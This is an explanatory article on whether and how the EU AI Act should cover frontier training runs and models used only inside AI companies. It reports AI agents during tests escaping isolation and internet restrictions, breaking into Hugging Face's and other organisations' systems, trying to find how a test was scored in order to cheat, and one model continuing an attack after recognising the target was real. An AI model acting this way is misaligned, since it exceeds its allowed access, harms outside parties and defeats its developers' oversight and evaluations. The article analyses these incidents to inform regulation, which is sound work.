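# Proposals to extend the EU AI Act to frontier training runs and internal deployment

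## What does the AI Act require of companies that build the most advanced models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages since then. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which developers use to build such applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its answers to questions about the Act that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Chapter V is the part of the Act that mainly applies to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train some of the largest models.

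Chapter V applies to a model once its developer places it on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 3 defines this as the first time anyone makes the model available there as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name is the model's *provider*, and the duties in Chapter V apply to providers.

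In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that placing a general-purpose model on the market still triggers the obligations for such models.

### The two tiers

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model, which Article 3(63) defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its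 capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers that release a model and its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) under a free and open licence do not have to provide the documentation for the AI Office or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

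The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3 ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to large-scale effects on the EU market, on health, safety and security, on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

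Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 also sets a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects.

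Article 55 adds four duties for this tier, on top of those in Article 53. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
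- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure on which it runs, with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

All four duties require the company to run a process. Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a release becomes unlawful, and the company does not need approval to publish a model. The Act's general definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so a near miss in a laboratory would not trigger the incident duty. The risk-assessment duty has the widest wording of the four, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use.

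### One model, from plan to release

Suppose an American company decides to build a new model and sell it in Europe. The work passes through six stages, although in practice they overlap and the company may go back and forth between them.

When planning a model, engineers settle its design, gather data and reserve chips, so they can estimate early how much computation the project will take. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider may already have to notify the Commission, since Article 52 gives it two weeks to do so once it knows that a model will meet the condition for the upper tier.

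Pre-training comes next, the longest and traditionally the most expensive computation. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights until it is good at predicting text, code or images. The company needs no permit for this, and no official has to inspect it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market, and the European Commission's general guide to the Act repeats the exclusion. Some of the later duties still affect this stage in practice. A provider cannot document its training process or summarise its training content after release unless it kept records during training, and a copyright policy is of little use if the company adopts it after collecting the data.

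After pre-training, developers train the raw model further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems, and teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Article 51 counts cumulative computation, so this later training may push a model over the threshold even if it was below it after pre-training.

Then the company tests the model, often with outside specialists, to find out what it can do and how it fails. The evaluation and adversarial testing that Article 55 requires would normally take place at this stage. The company has good reason to do them now, because the duties apply in full on the day of release.

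Internal deployment may begin before testing ends. Staff may use the model for months to write software, run experiments or help build its successor, and the company does not have to release it afterwards. The Act gives the least guidance on this stage. Article 3 defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU, but the Act uses the phrase only for systems. How far other provisions fill this gap for models is legally contested.

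Under Article 54, a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Once the model is on the market, all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 clearly apply. The company must keep the documentation up to date, continue to manage the risks and report serious incidents.

Official statements leave it unclear how the Act applies before a model is released. The European Commission's guide puts development before release outside the Act. Yet in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, the Commission writes that providers must notify it when they know that they "are developing" one of the most advanced models. The two statements are consistent if the notification duty covers only companies that intend to enter the market, but that reading leaves open what happens when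 a company has no such intention.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity don't specify exactly what a provider must do. The Code of Practice provides more detail. Independent experts drafted it with the participation of companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright help all providers show that they comply with Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers in the upper tier.

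Signing the Code is voluntary, and the duties in the Act bind companies whether or not they sign, but signing makes enforcement more predictable. When the European Commission (2025) invited companies to sign, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission judges those means case by case.

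Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in early August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's September 2026 list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all develop large models, are not on the list. Most of the leading Western developers have therefore accepted the Code's safety chapter, which gives it considerable weight in practice, but a company's promise to follow a code is weaker than a statutory duty with the same content.

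### What the AI Office can do

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which it exercises through the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Office can begin by requesting the documentation that a provider has drawn up and any further information needed to assess compliance.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers are strong on paper, because outside testers who can only type questions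 into a finished product learn much less about a model than the staff who built it.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures on a first finding of infringement, including an order that keeps a model off the market.

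Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, for withholding information or supplying false information, for refusing access to a model, and for ignoring a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

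Much of the enforcement system, like the duties, is built around placing models on the market. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all presuppose a model that customers can obtain or soon will be able to. Article 93 does not mention a power to halt a training run or end a model's use inside a company, though a broad reading of "mitigation measures" might partly allow this.

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models reached the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change these dates. During the year without sanctions, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission says such dialogues are still its first tool of choice, with formal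 powers in reserve.

The enforcement staff is small for the task. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU presented a team of 38 people on 31 July 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy organisation Pour Demain had already judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Proposals for new duties on providers need to account for who would read the resulting notices and reports.

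### Three proposals for the time before release

Proposals to extend the Act to earlier stages take three main forms. A notification duty would require a company to tell the authorities about a large training run, ideally before it starts and whatever the company plans to do with the model. A reporting duty would cover internal deployment, requiring the company to describe how its own staff and software use its most capable models, what risks it has found and what safeguards it has put in place. Licensing goes furthest, because the company would need permission before it trains or uses such a model, and the authority could refuse.

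These proposals matter because the Act's clearest duties, in Articles 53 and 55, apply only once a model is placed on the market. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release its best model, in which case those duties would apply late or not at all. If every powerful model went on sale soon after training, earlier supervision would add little beyond advance warning.

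## Why regulate a model before anyone outside the company can use it?

Supporters of earlier supervision argue that AI companies use their best models internally for long periods before release, that these models now help build their successors, and that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

### How long and how heavily companies use unreleased models

*Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), collects what developers have disclosed about internal use. The only figure for how long it lasts before release is for GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. More recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's capabilities and risks, show that internal use can begin before training ends. Anthropic wrote that it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6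 during the late stages of training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release, and OpenAI reported internal use of a version of GPT-5.5 that was not yet final. None of these later disclosures includes how many weeks or months internal use lasted, and competition may have shortened the gap since GPT-4.

Some models never reach customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June 2026 the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Duties that begin at release may never apply to such a model.

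Internal use is also heavy. Much of it involves agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. By the middle of that month, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices the company charges customers. These figures cover agents in general, so they show how much the companies rely on their own AI, but not how much of the work unreleased models do.

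### AI that helps to build the next AI

The main concern about internal use is that a model may help to design and train a more capable successor. Pistillo summarises the fear that this could speed up progress so much that people can no longer understand, audit or control the resulting systems. A law that applies from release would cover the model only after it had done this work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. The main sources are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. All the figures in the table are self-reported.

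| Company's figure | How the company measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Share of all code added | Counts the amount of code, not its quality or importance |
| Research staff at Anthropic produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI (March 2026) | Median answer in a poll of 130 employees | Staff judged their own output, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower |
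| Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model about 52 times faster (April 2026), against about 3 times for an earlier model in May 2025 | A test that Anthropic repeats for each release; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | The task is narrow, and people fixed the goal in advance |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | A Claude-based agent sorted tasks found in internal records | An AI model rated the work of AI models |
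| Agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 days for each day of human labour in mid-August 2026 | Total running time of agents, counted in eight-hour days | Measures time spent, not useful results |

The 26% figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. Researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an AI agent classified 15,000 tasks from the sample, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude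 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed human intervention at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced, and OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI warns that writing code and running experiments faster will not necessarily speed up research at the same rate, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and the supply of chips may also become one.

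Independent evidence is limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research with access to extensive private data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

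In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers cannot settle that question from the public evidence. A duty to report to an authority could help, because an outsider could then check the company's conclusions without the company having to reveal its trade secrets to competitors.

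### Harm during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and use security flaws, and ran them with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. The model that did most of this was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

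Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as calling Europe's response "silence".

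OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate from its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

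The outsiders took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or how the company handled the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, models gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another,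 a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. The company saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own goals. Still, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the internal research model stopped. Anthropic carried out the review with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, and was discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

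OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, and Anthropic both concluded that the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. Developers remove safeguards during testing for a good reason: they need to know what the underlying model can do, and Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing. But a model may therefore have fewer protections before release than after it, which is a strong argument for supervising it earlier.

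### How strong is the case?

The incidents are the best-supported part of the case. The companies admitted them against their own interest, Hugging Face detected one of them independently, and outside researchers examined over a thousand transcripts from it. There is also good evidence that companies use unreleased models, but little on how long they do so. The claim about AI research is the hardest to judge. The figures point to a rapid change in how developers work, but they come from the companies themselves, and it is uncertain how much faster the models are improving as a result. A case for new duties would therefore be weaker if it rested only on runaway progress than if it rested on what has already happened in testing.

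Even so, there are four general objections to regulating before release.

Far fewer people can misuse an unreleased model, since a criminal can't ask it for help with a weapon or a fraud if only employees have access. That is a good reason not to apply every duty for released models before release. But nobody misused the models in the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them a task, and the models went beyond what their developers intended. The number of people with access is a poor guide to this kind of risk when a small staff can run thousands of agents at once. Keeping a model inside the company also means that fewer outsiders can notice its faults.

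Critics can also point out that companies already have strong reasons to secure their models. A break-in damages a developer's reputation, and a stolen model helps its competitors. These incentives work to some extent. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and OpenAI paused part of its training. But the incentives did not work in time. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the company resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident.

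Outside organisations bore part of the harm, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent such failures. Anthropic began looking for them only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own, which suggests that one company's report can help others find the same problem. A reporting duty would make this sharing depend less on each company's willingness to disclose. It would not solve the underlying technical problem. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

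Existing law may be enough for a limited harm with a known victim, since hacking is already a crime and a company that damages someone else's systems may have to pay compensation. But criminal law on hacking generally depends on a person's intent, and no person directed these attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Victims can seek compensation only if they know about the harm, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Both kinds of law also apply mainly after the damage is done, which is of little use if the damage is very large or if no court could trace it to one company.

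The last objection is that early rules may burden harmless research. Most training runs and internal tools endanger nobody, and researchers who have to file a report before each experiment will run fewer experiments. If the rules make testing expensive or legally risky, companies may also test less, or less realistically, and learn less about their models before selling them.

A threshold such as the Act's 10^25 FLOP would exempt most researchers, because few organisations can afford training on that scale. Developers that already count their agents and classify their tasks could report this information at modest extra cost. Some of them favour disclosure rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls mandatory transparency about safety practices a practical first step that would give policymakers evidence on whether to go further. OpenAI wrote that it and other companies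 should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules in September. Large companies can absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small ones, so their support doesn't prove that the burden would be light for everyone.

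After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, within the reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) that the company analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures cover one week at one company and don't measure the value of the delayed work, but they suggest that restricting one dangerous model need not stop a laboratory's work.

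The reply to the objection about research is strongest for notification and reporting, because the work can continue while an authority reads about it. It is weaker for licensing, because a company has to wait for permission even if its model isn't dangerous, and an authority that hasn't yet seen the model may find it hard to tell whether it is.

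## Does the AI Act already cover models that are used only inside the company?

Some of the proposed duties would be unnecessary if the AI Act already covered internal deployment. The Act does not use the term "internal deployment", so the answer depends on reading several provisions together, most of which are modelled on EU law for ordinary products.

The Act can cover an AI system that a company uses only internally, but the duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the model has been placed on the market. Staff usually use a model through a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files, and most of the legal dispute is about whether the duties for models then apply as well.

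For models that a company later releases, the dispute concerns a fairly short period. According to Pistillo, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a model never leaves the company, the dispute is about whether the duties ever apply.

Pistillo's commentary of May 2026 is the most detailed analysis of the question. He regards it as open, but argues that the most coherent reading of the Act would cover most internal use in the EU. An earlier version of the commentary came out with *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

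### Four ways to cover an internal system

Article 2(1) sets out who the Act applies to. Pistillo finds four possible grounds there for applying the Act to a system that only the developer's own staff can use.

The most direct argument rests on the phrase "putting into service". Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use to a deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) or "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define supply, but Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as it does in other EU product law. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether its users are customers or employees. So a developer that lets staff in its EU office use an internal system puts it into service there, wherever the developer has its headquarters. This argument needs only an ordinary reading of the text. However, it covers only use "in the Union", and it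 is still unclear whether that includes an employee in Europe logging in to software that runs on American servers.

Pistillo also considers whether internal use could amount to placing a system on the market. Article 3(10) covers supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's regulation on deforestation includes use in the trader's own business. On that basis, a company that equips its staff with a system is acting commercially. But this stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", since nobody outside the company receives anything. It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, as Pistillo concedes, even though Article 2(1)(a) uses both phrases.

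Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, regardless of where the system comes from or whether it is on sale. A French subsidiary could therefore be the deployer of a system that its parent company built and runs in California. Pistillo thinks even individual employees could qualify, but this is less convincing because employees normally use their employer's tools under the employer's authority.

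Article 2(1)(c) has the longest geographical reach. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that uses an internal system to automate AI research abroad and passes the results to staff in Europe, who use them. Recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so a research report or a piece of code would probably qualify. Recital 22 refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which would exclude results that arrive there by accident.

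However, covering the system achieves little by itself. The Act places few duties on a system unless it is high-risk, and the high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants but not software that writes code or designs experiments. The main practical gain would be supervision. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and Article 75a lets it inspect the company's premises and interview people there. The duties to assess systemic risk, secure the model and report serious incidents are all in Chapter V and apply to models rather than systems.

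### From the system to the model

Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. This suggests that a company can use its own model without taking on any duties for it. Zhang Ying draws this conclusion in the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), arguing that the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together exclude unreleased research models and leave a structural gap in the law.

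The main reply comes from Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they explain its purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text. It provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo's argument then takes three steps:

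1. A model needs other components, such as an interface, tools and access rights, before staff can do much with it, so internal use nearly always involves an AI system.
2. When the developer gives staff in the EU access to that system, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models apply.

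Pistillo illustrates the first step with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has improved Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Only a model that staff used without a surrounding system would not be covered, and he expects such cases to be rare.

He also argues that it would be inconsistent for the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models within them, because it would then apply to a company's weaker, specialised AI but not to its most capable AI. He acknowledges that this result may not be absurd, because other commentators see the duties for general-purpose models as a lighter version of those for systems.

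The argument is weakest at its third step, which depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot justify departing from the rule's wording. Pistillo relies on that case law when he rejects a broad research exemption suggested by Recital 109. A company could use it to argue against him that Recital 97 adds a trigger for models that is not in Article 2(1)(a). He would probably answer that the recital only explains "placing on the market", a phrase that the article contains. A court could accept either view.

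Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exemption suggests that the drafters thought some internal use would trigger the duties, since it would otherwise have no purpose. It is also hard for an AI company to be sure that it meets either condition. If an unreleased model writes the code of a product that customers pay for, the company may have trouble showing that the model's work is not essential to providing that product.

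The next sentence of the recital limits the exemption further. Because of their potential for serious harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Coming directly after the exemption, this most naturally means that purely internal use doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, a category that would include nearly all the models in this debate. On a narrower reading, the "relevant" obligations are only those that the articles already impose. The sentence would then remove the exemption for internal processes but wouldn't make the obligations start any earlier.

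The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to the view that the Act covers models used only inside the company. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for "internal processes". Given Recital 97, the Commission presumably means processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

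### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" from the definition of a general-purpose model until they reach the market. This may be the hardest provision to answer for those who argue that the Act already covers internal models, because a model that works as a research assistant fits the wording quite literally. A model outside the definition also cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

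Recital 97 describes the AI Act's research exclusion as covering models that companies use for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts or maintains a product would not qualify. The exclusion also ends once the company places the model on the market, which Pistillo argues happens when EU staff start using it through a system. But the provisions are circular, because Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once the company integrates it into a system, while under Article 3(63) a model in research use is not yet a general-purpose model. Which provision prevails depends on which one a court applies first, and the Act does not specify an order.

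The exclusion in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development lasts until a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads it as covering work that people do on a model, not work that the model later does for the company. On this reading, it covers training runs, fine-tuning and safety tests, but not a finished model that helps to build its successor. It therefore ends when internal deployment begins, at least for a system that staff use in the EU. Recital 25 supports this view, because it provides that the Act applies once a company puts into service a system that results from such research. But it is hard to tell when internal deployment begins, because companies adjust their models while staff are already using them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

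This exclusion matters for the July incidents because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. So even if a court accepted all of Pistillo's arguments on internal use, the Act might still not cover a test of an unreleased model that goes wrong. If a model already on the market had taken part in the same test, Article 55 would apply to it without this difficulty.

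Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, to which the Act applies once the system is in service. To draw the line, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. He would exempt models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour, and models built for research into how neural networks work. He wouldn't exempt a system that makes training more efficient or extends the abilities of the next commercial model.

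The analogy with chemicals is tentative, as he admits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific whatever its scale. A test based on purpose would be no easier to apply, since a method from basic research may go into next year's product. The wording also leaves a possible loophole for a company that builds a special research system around a general-purpose model, because the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models" and might apply to the system alone.

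A developer would still struggle to describe an AI assistant as purely scientific if it helps to build a model the developer wants to sell. Researchers outside industry may also overestimate the research exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary publication of research can trigger the Act in many more cases than the field realises.

### Gaps that remain if the Act applies

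Most other recent readings reach the same cautious conclusion. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts with the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. She argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also think that most internal use of general-purpose models would trigger the Act through Recital 97. They cite Pistillo's 2025 version for the main steps and thank him for his comments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They then ask how well the EU's rules would work if they did apply. They compare the Act with American laws and proposals and find three gaps.

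One is uncertainty about scope. They are more confident than Pistillo about Article 2(6), and write that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not count as scientific research.

The second problem is that compliance rules assume a stable product, while a company can change an internal system every day. Staff may train it further on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models without issuing a new version. The Code of Practice handles this better than a yearly review would, because it ties new assessments to changes in a model's computing power or tools. But the provider decides whether a change is material, so a company could judge each of twenty small changes immaterial, even if together they make the system much more capable.

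The third gap is information. Customers, researchers and journalists can notice what a released model does but not what an internal one does, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs certain facts to show that it has jurisdiction, but needs jurisdiction to demand those facts. The problem is less severe with the leading developers, which already sell models in the EU, than with a company that sells nothing there. The AI Office knows which developers to ask, but not which unreleased models to ask about.

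The information gap also depends partly on the dispute over scope. Kwon and Casper point out that a company must submit the Code's detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market, so for internal models the AI Office would mostly see a general description of the company's safety process. But if Recital 97 treats a model in internal use as placed on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal models too. Their third gap would then be partly a failure to enforce existing duties.

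### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's Safety and Security chapter addresses internal use more explicitly than the Act does. It defines the use of a model to include use by the signatory itself, and lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must send the AI Office a model report that describes how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, and whether they will use other AI to do so.

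Signatories also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life cycle, and to develop, release or use the model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Taken literally, this promise requires a company to make that judgement before its staff rely on the model. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Kwon and Casper note that it could treat an internal environment as safer and apply weaker safeguards there.

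All this applies only to models that the Act covers. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run. The Code can therefore apply to months of internal use before a model reaches customers, but the life-cycle language doesn't settle whether there are any duties for a model that will never have customers. Pistillo separates the question of when duties begin from the question of whether they exist, and official statements about the "whole life cycle" are easy to misread without that distinction.

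### A research assistant in San Francisco and Paris

Suppose an American developer trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and decides not to sell it. Staff in San Francisco connect it to the company's code, experiment records and chips, and use it to plan experiments and write code for the next model. A month later, the Paris office gets access too. The table shows how the arguments change with how the company uses the model.

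| Use of the model | Best argument that the duties for models apply | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in San Francisco use it, and no results go to Europe | None of the four grounds in Article 2(1) fits well | The company needs no further defence |
| Staff in San Francisco use it and send results to Paris | Article 2(1)(c) covers output that people use in the EU | This covers the system, but the company has not put it into service in the EU |
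| Staff in Paris log in and use it for AI research | Own use in the EU counts as putting the system into service, and Recital 97 extends this to the model | Article 2(1)(a) requires placing on the market for models, and Article 3(63) leaves out research use |
| Staff in Paris also use it to maintain a product on sale | As above, and research is no longer its sole purpose | Only the objection based on Article 2(1)(a) remains strong |
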